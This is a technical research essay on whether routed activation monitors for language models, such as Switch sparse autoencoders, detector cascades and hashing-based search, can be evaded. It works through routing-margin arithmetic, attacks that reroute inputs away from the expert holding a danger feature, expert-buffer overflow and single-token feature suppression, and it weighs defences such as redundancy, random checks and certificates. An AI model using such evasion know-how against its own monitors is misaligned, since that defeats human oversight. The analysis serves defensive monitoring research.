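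The training objective gives a reason to expect a router to handle dangerous inputs poorly. A face detector's first stage has to discard most of the 50,000 or so windows in an image while almost never discarding a face. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones observe that the standard training method does not aim for this, because it penalizes missed faces and false alarms equally. When they penalized missed faces more heavily, their detector produced half as many false alarms at a 91% detection rate. The Switch SAE's router is trained on an objective much further from the right one, with no term for detecting anything. In the experiments of Mudide and colleagues, the router held at most 0.3% of the SAE's parameters but selected which of the others the SAE used.

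### How far an activation must move

A small example shows why the router can be the easier target. Suppose an activation has three numbers, x = (1.2, 1.0, 4). The danger feature lies along the third axis, so its value is 4. Only expert 1 contains this feature, and expert 1 raises an alarm if the feature's value is above 1. The router scores expert 1 with the weights (1, 0, 0) and expert 2 with (0, 1, 0). Expert 1 gets 1.2 and expert 2 gets 1.0, so expert 1 runs and raises the alarm.

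The *routing margin* is the smallest change to an activation that alters which expert the router picks. For two experts with weights w1 and w2 it is the difference between their scores divided by the length of the difference between their weights:

margin = (w1 · x − w2 · x) / |w1 − w2|

Here the scores differ by 0.2, and w1 − w2 = (1, −1, 0) has length √2, so the margin is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14. Moving the activation just past (1.1, 1.1, 4) makes the router pick expert 2. The danger feature still has its full value of 4, but nothing checks it. Suppressing the feature directly would require lowering the third number from 4 to 1, a change of 3, or about 21 times the margin.

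If the router's weights for expert 1 are changed to (1, 0, 1), the danger feature also counts towards the choice of expert 1. Expert 1's score becomes 1.2 + 4 = 5.2, which is 4.2 higher than expert 2's. The two experts' weights differ by (1, −1, 1), which has length √3, so the margin rises to 4.2/√3 ≈ 2.4. The router is still the easier target, but only slightly. If the danger feature's weight were about 1.5, changing the route would take as large a change as suppressing the feature.

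Whether routing weakens the monitor therefore depends on how much weight the router gives the danger feature, and training for reconstruction and balance puts little pressure on the router to give weight to a rare feature. No one seems to have published routing margins for a Switch SAE, so we don't know whether real margins are closer to 0.14 or 2.4.

### When sound parts make an unsound whole

The best experimental support comes from image classifiers. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, studied classifiers that can certify an answer, which means guaranteeing that no change to the image smaller than a set size ε can alter it. Some researchers had combined several such classifiers in a cascade, which tries them in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer, and had counted that answer as certified for the cascade as a whole.

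Mangal and colleagues prove that this is a mistake. Suppose that, for one image, classifier A does not certify its answer and classifier B certifies the answer "cat". The cascade returns "cat" as certified. For a second image less than ε away, A may certify the answer "dog". The cascade tries A first, so it now answers "dog". Neither classifier has broken its own guarantee, because B still answers "cat" for the second image. The cascade's answer changed because the small change to the image affected which classifier's answer it returned.

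They then looked for such cases in published cascades for two standard small-image datasets. In the worst case, a cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 97% on the test images, but its accuracy under attack was 11%. In almost all the experiments, the cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best single member, so using that member alone, without the selection step, would have been safer.

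The attacker of these cascades had full knowledge of the classifiers and could adjust every pixel freely, whereas an adversary of an activation monitor has to work through text and seldom has the weights. Even so, testing each of a monitor's experts separately, however thoroughly, doesn't establish that the routed monitor is robust.

Work in two other fields offers weaker support. Kapralov and colleagues prove that adaptive queries can force a hash-based search to miss a near neighbour even when the hash functions are secret. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that the safety a mixture-of-experts model gains from ordinary fine-tuning can depend partly on which experts run.

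### The case that routing makes little difference

Monitors without routers already fail against adversaries who adapt to them, and Kramár and colleagues cite an argument that preventing this is extremely hard and may be impossible. An adversary can evade a routed monitor by either crossing the routing margin or suppressing the feature, so routing adds a weakness only if the margin is smaller than the change needed to suppress the feature.

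Suppose the danger feature in the example had a value of 1.1 instead of 4. An adversary could bring it down to the alarm threshold with a change of 0.1, less than the routing margin of 0.14 under the original weights. The router would then make no difference to how easily the adversary could cause a miss. Routing does the most harm when the feature is strong, because without a router the adversary would need a large change to cause a miss. We can therefore learn little about the risk a router adds on clear signals from monitors that miss weak or disguised ones.

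A second argument is that the router and the features read the same activation, so an adversary may be unable to change one without disturbing the other. Mudide and colleagues found some support for this when they plotted about 65,000 features of a Switch SAE with eight experts. The encoder features tended to cluster by expert, which suggests that each expert handles a particular region of activation space. If the danger feature points towards its own expert's region, a strong danger signal also helps route the activation to that expert. The weights (1, 0, 1) represent this case.

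The plot shows only the general layout, though, not how the router treats any single feature. An expert in an SAE of that size has about 8,000 features. Suppose its features are at right angles to one another and the router's weights for the expert average them equally. The weight on any one feature is then about 1/√8,000, or 0.01. Replacing the 1 in (1, 0, 1) with 0.01 gives a margin of about 0.17, hardly more than the original 0.14. Real features within a cluster share a common direction, which would help, but frequent features probably influence the router's weights much more than rare ones.

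The changed request must also still get the harmful answer. If the model needs the danger feature at its full value to give that answer, the adversary cannot lower the third number at all. With the weights (1, 0, 1), the shortest way across the wall would reduce it from 4 to 2.6. Keeping it at 4 and changing only the first two numbers takes a change of 4.2/√2 ≈ 3.0, compared with 2.4 without this requirement. With the original weights, the requirement makes no difference, because the shortest way across leaves the third number unchanged. The requirement therefore makes evasion harder only when the monitor's router already responds to the danger.

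Evasion is even harder in text, because a harmful answer usually runs over many tokens. Suppose five tokens carry the danger feature, the router misdirects each with a probability of 20%, and one correctly routed token is enough to raise the alarm. If the errors are independent, the monitor misses all five only 0.03% of the time. But neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a change of topic or style could misroute all five together, which would keep the miss rate at 20%.

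There is also good evidence that selecting what to compute need not reduce accuracy on ordinary data. Viola and Jones compared one face classifier that used 200 image features with a cascade of ten classifiers that used 20 each. The cascade was about as accurate and nearly ten times as fast. RouteGuard's best version scored 91.5 for unsafe content, against 91.4 for the best single model that Mo and colleagues trained on the same data. Specialisation even helped in some areas, such as agent safety, where a small expert trained only for that area scored 94 and a model of the same size trained on everything scored 81.

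Unfamiliar inputs can hurt a classifier with no router nearly as much as a badly routed one. On conversations from sources absent from the training data, the F1 score fell to 29 with the weakest of the simpler routers. A single model with 8 billion parameters and no router fell from 91 to 37 on the same conversations, while RouteGuard's largest version scored 66. However, none of these inputs came from someone trying to exploit the router.

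The closest thing to a direct test under attack used image models. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) found that attacks often changed which experts ran, but the model still made fewer errors than an unrouted model of the same design. They suggest that experts on either side of a routing boundary compute similar things. A monitor lacks that protection if only one of its experts contains the danger feature.

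Perhaps the best argument for this position is that a monitor without a router would cover far fewer features for the same computation. With the computation that the 24,576-feature Switch SAE with 128 experts needs per token, it could check only 320. If the router sends 95% of dangerous inputs to the right expert, the routed monitor skips the relevant feature on the other 5%, but the small monitor lacks 24,256 of the features. Routing therefore still leaves fewer gaps for a developer who needs broad coverage but doesn't have the computation to run the full encoder. A developer who worries about only a few dangers can include the features for them among the 320 and do without a router.

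### The case that designers can secure the routing

The third position is that developers can improve the router. One way is to change its training objective. A developer could run every expert on the training data, record which expert's danger features respond, and train the router to pick that expert, much as Mo and colleagues trained theirs on labels for the kind of harm. This would take more compute during training but not during monitoring. However, the router Mo and colleagues trained is a language model with up to 8 billion parameters, while each expert has 0.6 billion. Their work shows that good routing is possible, but not that a router with a few thousand weights per expert could match it. Better training would also reduce accidental misses more reliably than deliberate ones, because an adversary looks for inputs unlike those in the training data.

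If the monitor ran the expert the router picks plus another chosen at random for each token, its choice of experts would be harder to predict, and an adversary could no longer rely on a route that worked before. The table shows the effect for the 24,576-feature SAE on GPT-2 small. These figures are for the case where the router misdirects every token that carries the danger feature, only one expert contains the feature, and that expert always detects it when it runs.

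| | 16 experts | 128 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Saving over the full encoder, one expert | 16-fold | 77-fold |
| Saving with one random expert added | 8-fold | 48-fold |
| Chance of detecting the feature on one token | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| Chance of detecting it on at least one of 50 tokens | 97% | 33% |

With 16 experts, the random check is very effective against long harmful answers and still cuts computation by a factor of eight, but with 128 experts it catches only a third of these answers because each random draw covers a smaller part of the dictionary. The designs that save the most computation therefore benefit least from this defence.

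A developer can also choose whole inputs at random to run through the full encoder. Doing this for 1% of traffic would reduce the 77-fold saving to about 43-fold. Someone who made 100 harmful requests would have a 37% chance of avoiding every such check. The operator would learn from the checks what the router is missing, but usually after the model has answered. Making a single secret random draw and reusing it, as in LSH, gives less protection, because an attacker can gradually infer the draw from the monitor's answers. Andoni and colleagues prove that a search can keep its draw hidden, but this requires extra resources, which for some of their methods include storage that grows with the square root of the number of queries.

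Redundancy means placing the danger feature in more than one expert, or running more experts on each input. If the monitor checks two copies and the router fails to reach each one 5% of the time, the miss rate would be 0.25% if the failures are independent, but 5% if they always coincide. An adversary would therefore try to make the router miss both copies on the same input. McKenzie and colleagues say that combining a probe with a second monitor should likewise help as long as the two make sufficiently uncorrelated errors.

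Mo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that overlap makes the router less important. They replaced the five specialists with five experts that each covered every category. Enlarging the router from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters clearly improved the version with specialists but did little for the version with overlapping experts. A poor choice of expert does less harm when every expert can recognise every danger. But five experts that each cover everything need five times the capacity, and a dictionary of millions of features has no room for that duplication.

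A less compute-intensive form of redundancy is to exempt the most important features from routing. In the SAE with 128 experts, scoring 320 danger features on every token would double the computation, but still use 38 times less than running the SAE without routing. The router could then not cause the monitor to miss those features. This works only for dangers the developer has anticipated, and one reason to monitor a large dictionary is to find the others.

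Certificates would give the strongest assurance. For a linear router, the routing margin is a certificate, since no smaller change to the activation can alter the route, and the monitor can calculate it from scores it already has. The monitor could run extra experts whenever the margin is small. Suppose the monitor in the three-number example runs both experts if the margin is below 0.5. The adversary would then have to move the activation until expert 2 leads by 0.5, a total change of 0.64 instead of 0.14. That is still far less than the change of 3 needed to suppress the feature. Raising the cutoff to 2.86 would increase the required change to 3, but in this example the monitor would then run both experts on most inputs of ordinary size.

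A certificate for the activation also doesn't bound how far a change of wording can move that activation. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) certify mixture-of-experts language models against changes of wording in *CertMoE*. They found that accounting for routing cut the share of broken certificates from over 30% to as little as 0% and roughly doubled the runtime.

The work of Mangal and colleagues is a warning here, because their cascades were vulnerable even though every part was certified. They propose instead that all the classifiers vote. A small change to the image cannot change a certified classifier's vote, so it cannot change the result if certified votes for one answer form a majority. This guarantee holds because there is no selection step, but without one the vote saves no computation.

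### What remains in dispute

An attack that changes an input's route may leave the monitor's verdict unchanged if the old and new experts both contain a feature that detects the danger. If only the old expert contains it, the monitor misses the danger. A researcher could measure how often this happens in a particular monitor by running all its experts on the same attacks and counting the dangers that only the skipped experts detect.

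The value of secrecy depends on how much an adversary can learn from the monitor's responses. Kapralov and colleagues assume the adversary learns after every query whether the search found the point, but a monitor that only logs its alarms does not reveal this. An operator can also close an account after a few alarms, a limit that the theory of adaptive search does not include. An adversary can avoid this limit by using several accounts or by practising on a copy of an openly published monitor.

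Mudide and colleagues found that 5 to 10% of a Switch SAE's features had near-duplicates, which they count as lost capacity. *Beyond Redundancy* proposes a design meant to remove such duplicates. In a monitor, duplicates could be useful backups, but those that arise by accident probably copy the wrong features. Mudide and colleagues suspect that Switch SAEs mainly duplicate frequent features, and signs of danger are rare.

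The extra computation that a guarantee requires should be judged against the computation that routing saves. A defence that doubled the computation used by the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested would still leave a 25-fold saving. A Switch SAE with 16 experts saves much less, so a defence that ran eight experts on each token would leave only about a twofold saving. An operator could instead use that computation for a larger monitor without a router, which has no routing step to secure.

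## How easily attacks change the choice of expert, and what follows

When an attack changes which expert a mixture-of-experts classifier uses, the classifier can still be accurate if its experts overlap. But if only one of a monitor's experts has a danger feature, the monitor can't detect that feature when an attack routes the input to a different expert. How often attacks change the route in classifiers is therefore a rough guide to what could happen to a monitor, but the accuracy that the classifiers retain greatly overstates how well such a monitor would work under attack.

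### When a different expert gives a different answer

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the constant is small, an attacker who may alter the input only slightly cannot do much. Puigcerver and colleagues derived an upper bound on this constant for a *smooth* mixture, which runs every expert and weights each output by the router's share:

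f(x) = Σ p_i(x) f_i(x)

Here f_i(x) is the output of expert i and p_i(x) is its share, which the softmax function calculates from the scores s_i · x. As x moves, the output can change because the experts' own outputs change or because the shares do. The bound has a term for each:

L_f ≤ max_i L_i + max_x |Σ p_i(x) f_i(x) (s_i − s̄(x))|

L_i is the Lipschitz constant of expert i, and s̄(x) is the share-weighted average of the router's weight vectors. For two experts that each output a single number, the router's term reduces to

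p_1 p_2 · |f_1 − f_2| · |s_1 − s_2|

The router adds sensitivity only near a wall between two routing regions, and only where the two experts disagree. When the router strongly favours one expert, the other's share is close to zero, which makes p_1 p_2 and the whole term close to zero. At the wall, both shares are 1/2 and p_1 p_2 reaches its maximum of 1/4, but the term is still zero if the two experts agree.

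Suppose expert 1 contains a danger feature and outputs 4, expert 2 lacks it and outputs 0, and the router's weight vectors are √2 apart, as in the earlier three-number example. At the wall, the router's term is 1/4 × 4 × √2 ≈ 1.4. An expert that outputs the feature's value has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the router more than doubles the bound. If expert 2 had a slightly weaker copy of the feature and output 3.8, the term would be about 0.07.

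A routed monitor runs only the top expert, so its output can jump when the top expert changes. In the example, the output drops from 4 to 0 at the wall, however small the step, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and the bound does not apply. The disagreement between the experts still determines the size of the drop.

Puigcerver and colleagues also prove that splitting the work among experts can make a model less sensitive. Their proof uses linear experts and fixes in advance which inputs each one receives. If different experts' inputs are at right angles, a single linear model for all the inputs must use the sum of the experts' weight vectors. For E weight vectors of equal length, this sum is √E times as long as each vector, so the single model is √E times as sensitive as each expert, or four times as sensitive with 16 experts. The advantage shrinks as the experts' inputs become more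 alike. The proof assumes that attacks can't change which expert receives an input, so it doesn't show that the router resists attack.

### Route changes that nobody aimed for

Puigcerver and colleagues tested the idea on V-MoE, an image classifier that cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. Every second feedforward layer in V-MoE is a mixture-of-experts layer whose router picks 2 of 32 experts for each patch. They trained it on a private Google image collection, fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and compared it with two models without routers. V-MoE uses 12.4 billion operations per image. The smaller unrouted model shares its basic design and uses 8.9 billion, while the larger one is about as accurate as V-MoE and uses 17.9 billion. On unaltered ImageNet images, V-MoE misclassified 17.8% and the smaller unrouted model misclassified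 19.3%.

The attack was *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It calculates how the classifier's error responds to each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, and repeats this 40 times while keeping each pixel's total change within a set limit. Over a wide range of limits, V-MoE made fewer errors than the smaller unrouted model and about as many as the larger one. V-MoE used 40% more computation than the smaller model, which may explain part of its lead, but the larger model used 44% more than V-MoE to get a similar result.

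Meanwhile the routes changed a great deal. For each patch, Puigcerver and colleagues divided the number of experts chosen both before and after the attack by the number chosen at either time. They averaged this fraction over all patches and subtracted the result from 1 to get a rate of change. A patch that keeps one of its two experts counts as 2/3, and a patch that loses both counts as 1. In layer 1, the rate rose to nearly 0.2 under the 40-step attack and to about 0.5 under 100 steps of AutoPGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size. A rate of 0.5 means that between 50% and 75% of patches got at least one new expert. Layer 1 gives the cleanest comparison with a monitor, because no earlier routing step has altered its inputs.

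AutoPGD more than doubled the route changes in that layer compared with the 40-step attack, but it caused only slightly more errors. Puigcerver and colleagues infer that the experts on either side of a routing boundary give similar outputs. They did not compare those outputs directly, but another of their results also suggests this. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, every version with more than two experts did about equally well under attack, so most of the experts seem to have been redundant. The experts cannot be interchangeable everywhere, since V-MoE would then be no more accurate than the unrouted model.

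Both attacks were designed to raise the classification error, and the route changes were a side effect. Puigcerver and colleagues also tried an attack that unbalanced the load between experts, which had no benefit, but unbalancing the load is a different aim from moving a particular token away from a particular expert. The 0.5 therefore shows how routes change when an attack doesn't target them.

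The share of tokens each expert receives is a poor measure of whether routes are stable. *FaceMoE* (2026) reports that each of the three experts in its face-recognition model still received about a third of the tokens under three standard attacks, and takes this as evidence of stable routing. But if an attack moved every token from expert 0 to expert 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 0, every route would change while the shares stayed about the same. In a more informative test, the researchers switched the experts on purpose. The model's top match was then the right person for 69.7% of faces, down from 76.2%, so it evidently kept most of its accuracy with the wrong experts.

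### Attacks aimed at the router

A stable route does not guarantee a correct answer either. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) tests whether a robust router is enough to make an image classifier robust. In its experiments, 76.3% of attacks left every choice of expert unchanged. The classifier still answered correctly in some of these cases (31.7% of all attacks) but gave a wrong answer in the rest (44.5%). The equivalent attack on a monitor would suppress the feature itself.

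In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked the router and the experts separately to find out which is weaker. Their classifiers had four experts, each a complete image-recognition network, and a router that picked one. For the router attack, they searched for a change to the picture that would alter the router's shares, assuming the experts still received the original. The expert attack did the reverse. They then fed the altered picture to the whole classifier, so the results for the router attack include any accidental harm to the experts.

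Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, ran similar tests on a classifier that recognises 101 kinds of human action in video clips. It also had four experts and used one of them. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' classifiers, it had already gone through *adversarial training*, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. Wang and colleagues compared standard PGD attacks with their own, which search for the directions in which the router's output changes fastest. Their strongest router attack also pushes the input towards the expert that the router originally ranked last.

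The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels in the ten-category pictures and the video clips, and by at most 2 in the 200-category pictures.

| Target of the attack | Zhang and colleagues, 10 categories | Zhang and colleagues, 200 categories | Wang and colleagues, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.1 | 82.1 | 49.2 |
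| Router, standard attack | 54.7 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Router, specialised attack | not tested | not tested | 23.5 |
| Router, specialised attack towards the last-ranked expert | not tested | not tested | 18.1 |
| Experts, standard attack | 3.1 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Whole model, standard attack | 52.5 | 34.5 | 22.1 |
| Router and whole model jointly, specialised attack | not tested | not tested | 5.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router, which they attribute to the router's simplicity. The video results make this doubtful as a general rule, because a router that seems robust may only have been tested against a weak attack. A standard attack on the video router lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 7 percentage points, but the specialised attacks lowered it by a further 19 and 24 points.

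One row in the table gives reason to doubt the results of the whole-model attack. On the ten-category pictures, that attack left 52.5% of answers correct, while the attack on the experts alone left 3.1% with the same limit on pixel changes. An attacker free to target any part of the model could have used the expert attack, so the true accuracy under attack is at most 3.1%. The whole-model attack did badly partly because picking one expert is a discrete step, which provides no useful gradient for a gradient-based attack. Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole-model attack with a smooth approximation of the router, which brought accuracy down to 46.0%, and with AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, which brought it down to 14.3%. Anyone who tests a routed monitor with gradient-based attacks could overestimate its robustness in the same way.

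The video results also suggest how much the substitute experts contribute. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit from 8 to 14 brightness levels, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 23.0% under the standard expert attack, but only from 18.1% to 15.8% under their strongest router attack. The router attack had probably already changed most of the routes it could at the lower limit. Random guessing among 101 actions would be right only 1% of the time, so the remaining correct answers probably came largely from substitute experts that could still recognise the action.

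Steering towards the last-ranked expert improved the attack by about 5 points, so in a classifier it matters which wrong expert runs. An adversary trying to evade a monitor may not have to be so selective, because if only one of 16 experts contains the danger feature, the other 15 will all miss it.

All these attackers had the classifier's weights. The attacks were much weaker without them. Wang and colleagues designed clips against one type of video classifier, which was only 20% accurate on them, but classifiers of two other types were 67% and 82% accurate on the same clips. An outsider who designs attacks against a substitute for a secret monitor could see a similar drop in success, although nobody has measured this for routers of monitors.

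### Training against a change of route

When Puigcerver and colleagues fine-tuned V-MoE with adversarial training, attacks generally changed fewer routes, but the model's error on unaltered ImageNet pictures rose from 17.8% to 49.8%. The unrouted model lost about as much accuracy, so the loss is not specific to routing.

Zhang and colleagues found that during ordinary adversarial training of their ten-category classifier, accuracy suddenly fell by more than 20 percentage points on unaltered pictures and by more than 10 on attacked ones. They attribute this to the router, which had started sending attacked pictures to an expert with little training against attacks. To fix this, they added a penalty for cases where the expert with the second-highest share responds differently to the attacked and the original picture. That expert is the most likely to take over when an attack changes the routing,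 so the penalty trains it to respond consistently if that happens. The penalty raised accuracy under the whole-model PGD attack from 53.7% to 69.1%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 79.1% to 77.8%. Under AutoAttack, the improved classifier was still only 54.4% accurate.

This remedy leaves the router as it was and makes a change of route less harmful. Accuracy under the router attack was lower with the penalty (72.3%) than without it (78.9%). A monitor's developer could copy the idea by training the runner-up expert to detect the danger too, which amounts to storing the feature twice.

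Wang and colleagues train the router as well. In each pass through the data, they first train it to keep its choice of expert under attack, then train the experts that attacks tend to send inputs to, and finally train the whole classifier. Accuracy under the strongest router attack rose from 18.2% to 51.9%, close to the 54.3% this classifier achieved without any attack. Under the joint attack, it rose from 6.2% to 34.0%. The classifier still needed 62% less computation than an unrouted one, because the extra work happens during training. These are the best results for any trained router in this group of studies. But Wang and colleagues tested the defence mainly with the kinds of attack they had used to train it, and an adversary who knew about the defence would look for other kinds.

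Their training also needs labelled examples, so a monitor's developer could use it only for known dangers.

A classifier sometimes withstands attacks better without a router. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) added mixture-of-experts layers to image classifiers and found that the layers improved robustness mostly when combined with adversarial training. They then switched the router off and sent every picture to the same expert, testing versions with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 experts. In three of the five versions, some experts used alone resisted attacks better than the complete model with its router. The best of these experts classified about 25% of attacked pictures correctly, up to 7.5 points more than a classifier with no experts.

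This happened with a penalty for uneven load called the switch loss, which plays the same role as the balancing penalty in the Switch SAE. Despite the penalty, the router sent most pictures to a few experts, which therefore received most of the training against attacks. A different penalty, based on entropy, spread the pictures more evenly and gave better results in most of the complete models. However, its experts were more specialised, and in ordinary training none of them matched the complete model on its own.

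### Routers that read language-model activations

A monitor's router reads a language model's activations, and two studies come closer to that setting than the studies of image classifiers do. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) shows that small random noise in a router's input can change which experts a language model uses. The proposed remedy is a small additional network that estimates how uncertain the router's scores are. In one version, the program draws several plausible sets of scores, averages each expert's resulting share and picks the experts with the highest averages. Across models from the Granite, Qwen and DeepSeek families, the approach made routing 38% more stable under noise while adding less than 1% to computation.

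Random noise is a mild test because it isn't aimed in any particular direction. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random change typically moves the activation towards a given wall by only about 1/√768 of its length, or 3.6%. If noise is just large enough to cross the wall, a change aimed straight at the wall could be about 28 times smaller. An adversary who writes text cannot steer an activation that precisely, but stability under noise is still weak evidence of stability under a deliberately chosen change. In *CertMoE*, certificates that ignored routing failed, which suggests that ordinary changes of wording can alter routes too.

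The other study, *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026), used routed probes, which are very close to a routed monitor. It compared a single linear probe on language-model activations with a set of specialised probes and a router that picks among them. The routed probes were more robust to random noise. The theory that explains this assumes that inputs come in several kinds, and that each kind uses its own block of the activation's numbers while the other blocks contain only noise. A single probe reads every block, so noise from the irrelevant ones enters its score, and the best it can do is shrink all its weights. A specialised probe can keep its weights larger because it reads only one block.

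Suppose the signal has variance 1, the noise has variance σ², and a share p of inputs are of a given kind. The best single probe then keeps a fraction p/(p + σ²) of the true weights for that kind, while the best specialised probe keeps 1/(1 + σ²). With four equally common kinds and σ² = 0.25, these fractions are 50% and 80%. Routing can therefore make a monitor more accurate as well as faster.

But Sun and colleagues assume in this part of the theory that the router always picks the right probe, which they justify for signals that are strong compared with the noise. If an adversary changed the route, the same assumptions would make the outcome as bad as possible. The routed probes are protected from noise because they read separate blocks, but for the same reason the substitute probe would read a block with no signal in it, and its score would be only noise.

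### When an expert has no room left

An expert can also fail to run although the router picked it. Systems that serve many users process their requests together in batches, and some of them limit how many tokens each expert may take from a batch, because fixed sizes make better use of the hardware. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual limit as

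capacity = round(k · C · T / n)

where T is the number of tokens in the batch, n the number of experts, k the number of experts per token and C the capacity factor. With C = 1, the experts have exactly enough room if the load is perfectly even. When an expert is full, the system sends further tokens to another expert or skips the expert's computation for them. In the most common scheme, tokens claim places in the order in which they appear in the batch, so one user's text can take the places that another user's tokens needed.

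Hayes and colleagues demonstrated this on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model that has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. Mixtral sets no capacity limit by default, so they added one. The target was the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", to which the model's most likely continuation was "2". The attacker controlled the other seven prompts in the batch, could see the model's output probabilities and could put the target last. With room for 38 of the batch's 96 tokens in each expert, the seven prompts eventually filled one expert completely. The target's token lost its place there, and "1" became the most likely answer. The result depended on the capacity factor:

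| Capacity factor C | Share of the batch that fits into one expert | Did the other prompts cause an error? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | yes |
| 1.6 | 40% | yes |
| 2 | 50% | no |
| 2.4 | 60% | no |
| 3.2 | 80% | no |
| 4 | 100% | no |

Only the last row is a guarantee, because an expert with room for the whole batch can accept every token. The rows from 2 to 3.2 show only that a simple random search failed, and Hayes and colleagues expect better search methods to be much more efficient. They call the setting a toy. An attacker would rarely control a whole batch and its order, although the same seven prompts also caused an error in one of two other sums the attacker had not prepared for.

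In another test, with room for 20 tokens per expert, the aim was to displace tokens rather than to cause a wrong answer. Six of the target's 12 tokens used a particular expert at the start, and none did after 28 steps. This result matters more for monitors, because an adversary would want the monitor to skip a token and would not care what it computed instead. A token that loses its place in a language model still passes to the next layer, but in a monitor it gets no score from the expert that contains the danger feature. Overflow could even happen without an attack, if many people make the same kind of dangerous request at once and fill the expert they all need.

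This weakness is the simplest one in routing to fix. An operator can give every expert room for the whole batch, or set no limit. That uses more memory and is somewhat less efficient, but a monitor's experts are tiny compared with those of a language model. Hayes and colleagues also list partial remedies, all of which stopped their attack: shuffling the order of requests, raising the capacity factor, and choosing experts at random in proportion to their shares instead of always taking the highest. Shuffling doesn't harm a monitor, but random choice does, because it will sometimes pass over the right expert on an input that nobody has tampered with. A monitor that doesn't have to react at once can also queue the surplus tokens and score them later.

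### How fragile an SAE is without a router

To judge what routing adds, we need to know how easily an adversary can disturb a monitor that computes everything. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this for ordinary SAEs with up to about 131,000 features on two Gemma models and Llama 3-8B. With full access to the model and the SAE, they replaced or added a single token in a short text and looked at which features were active at the end of it.

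When Gemma 2-9B was given harmful instructions, one well-chosen token left only about 20 to 30% of the originally active features among the most active. It could also nearly double the overlap with the features of an unrelated text. Targeting features individually, Li and colleagues could switch off about 90% of the active features they chose and switch on more than 60% of those they chose from an unrelated text.

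Harmless changes also affect which features are active, but less than attacks do. Replacing one word with a synonym left 66% to 73% of the active features in place, depending on the model, and never switched off any of the individual features that Li and colleagues selected. Accidental misses of a specific feature are therefore much rarer than deliberate ones.

The same altered texts had little effect on linear probes. Li and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations to recognise four broad concepts, including harmfulness. The probe's miss rate for harmful instructions rose by at most 2.3 percentage points, and the miss rates for the other concepts rose by at most 4.5. The activations still contained the information although the SAE's active features had changed. This doesn't show that the probes are robust, because the altered tokens were chosen to disturb the SAE. An attack on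 the probes themselves might be far more effective.

Part of the SAE's fragility probably comes from the selection step at the end of its encoder. In a TopK SAE, this step can drop a feature whose own score hasn't changed. If the SAE has no router, a developer can avoid this problem by reading the feature's score before the selection step.

The experiment tests one position in a short text, while a monitor can check every token of a long answer, so the result overstates how easily an adversary could hide a danger throughout a conversation. Still, it weakens one argument for routed monitors, that an adversary who controls only text has too little control over activations. With a single token, Li and colleagues could switch off most of the features they chose. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on a Switch SAE, so it is unknown whether a single token would also give an adversary enough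 control over a router.

### From classifiers to monitors

The difference between a classifier and a monitor comes down to what the substitute expert can do. Suppose an attack reroutes a share r of the dangerous inputs. If the right expert detects a share d of the inputs it receives and the substitute detects a share o, then

recall = (1 − r) · d + r · o

The model in *FaceMoE* kept 91% of its accuracy after its experts were switched. If a monitor's substitute experts were 91% as good as the right one, an attack that rerouted half the dangerous inputs would reduce detections by only about 4%. The video classifier of Wang and colleagues kept 32% of its original accuracy under the strongest router attack at the highest limit. At that quality, rerouting half the inputs would reduce detections by 34%. If only one expert contains the danger feature, o is zero and the monitor would lose 50% of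 its detections. Rerouting every dangerous input would then leave no detections, whereas the face-recognition model would still get most of its answers right if all its inputs were rerouted.

Both o and r are uncertain for a real Switch SAE. Its experts share some features, but probably not the rare ones, which makes o hard to estimate. For r, V-MoE's figure of 50 to 75% of patches rerouted in layer 1 comes from attackers who could adjust every pixel, and it includes patches that lost only one of their two experts. With one expert per token and text as the only input, r could be lower. On the other hand, those attackers weren't targeting the router, and the video results show that attacks can achieve much more when they do.

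Cascades need a separate estimate of r. A cascade's gate scores how dangerous an input is, and attacks on routers that sort inputs by content are weak evidence of how hard that score is to lower. In cascades, o is also zero for inputs that the gate wrongly clears.

A router can also add more failures to some monitors than to others. With single-token attacks and the access that Li and colleagues had, an adversary could already switch off about 90% of selected features in an SAE with no router, so a router could add at most about 10 percentage points of failures under those attacks. Probes that read the activations directly kept nearly all their accuracy on the same texts, so a router could add many more failures to them. If these results hold for attacks on the probes themselves, a developer takes a greater risk by adding a router to a bank of reliable probes than by adding one to an SAE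 whose features an adversary can already switch off.

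## Whether secret hash functions protect an approximate search

Unlike a trained router, locality-sensitive hashing depends on random choices that the operator can keep secret. This secrecy protects the search from people who write all their inputs beforehand, but much less from people who see how the search responds and adjust their next input.

### What the standard guarantee covers

The usual LSH guarantee covers only queries chosen without knowledge of the hash functions. For each such query, the chance of a miss is at most δ. If δ is one in a million, the chance of any miss among 1,000 queries chosen in advance is at most 0.1%.

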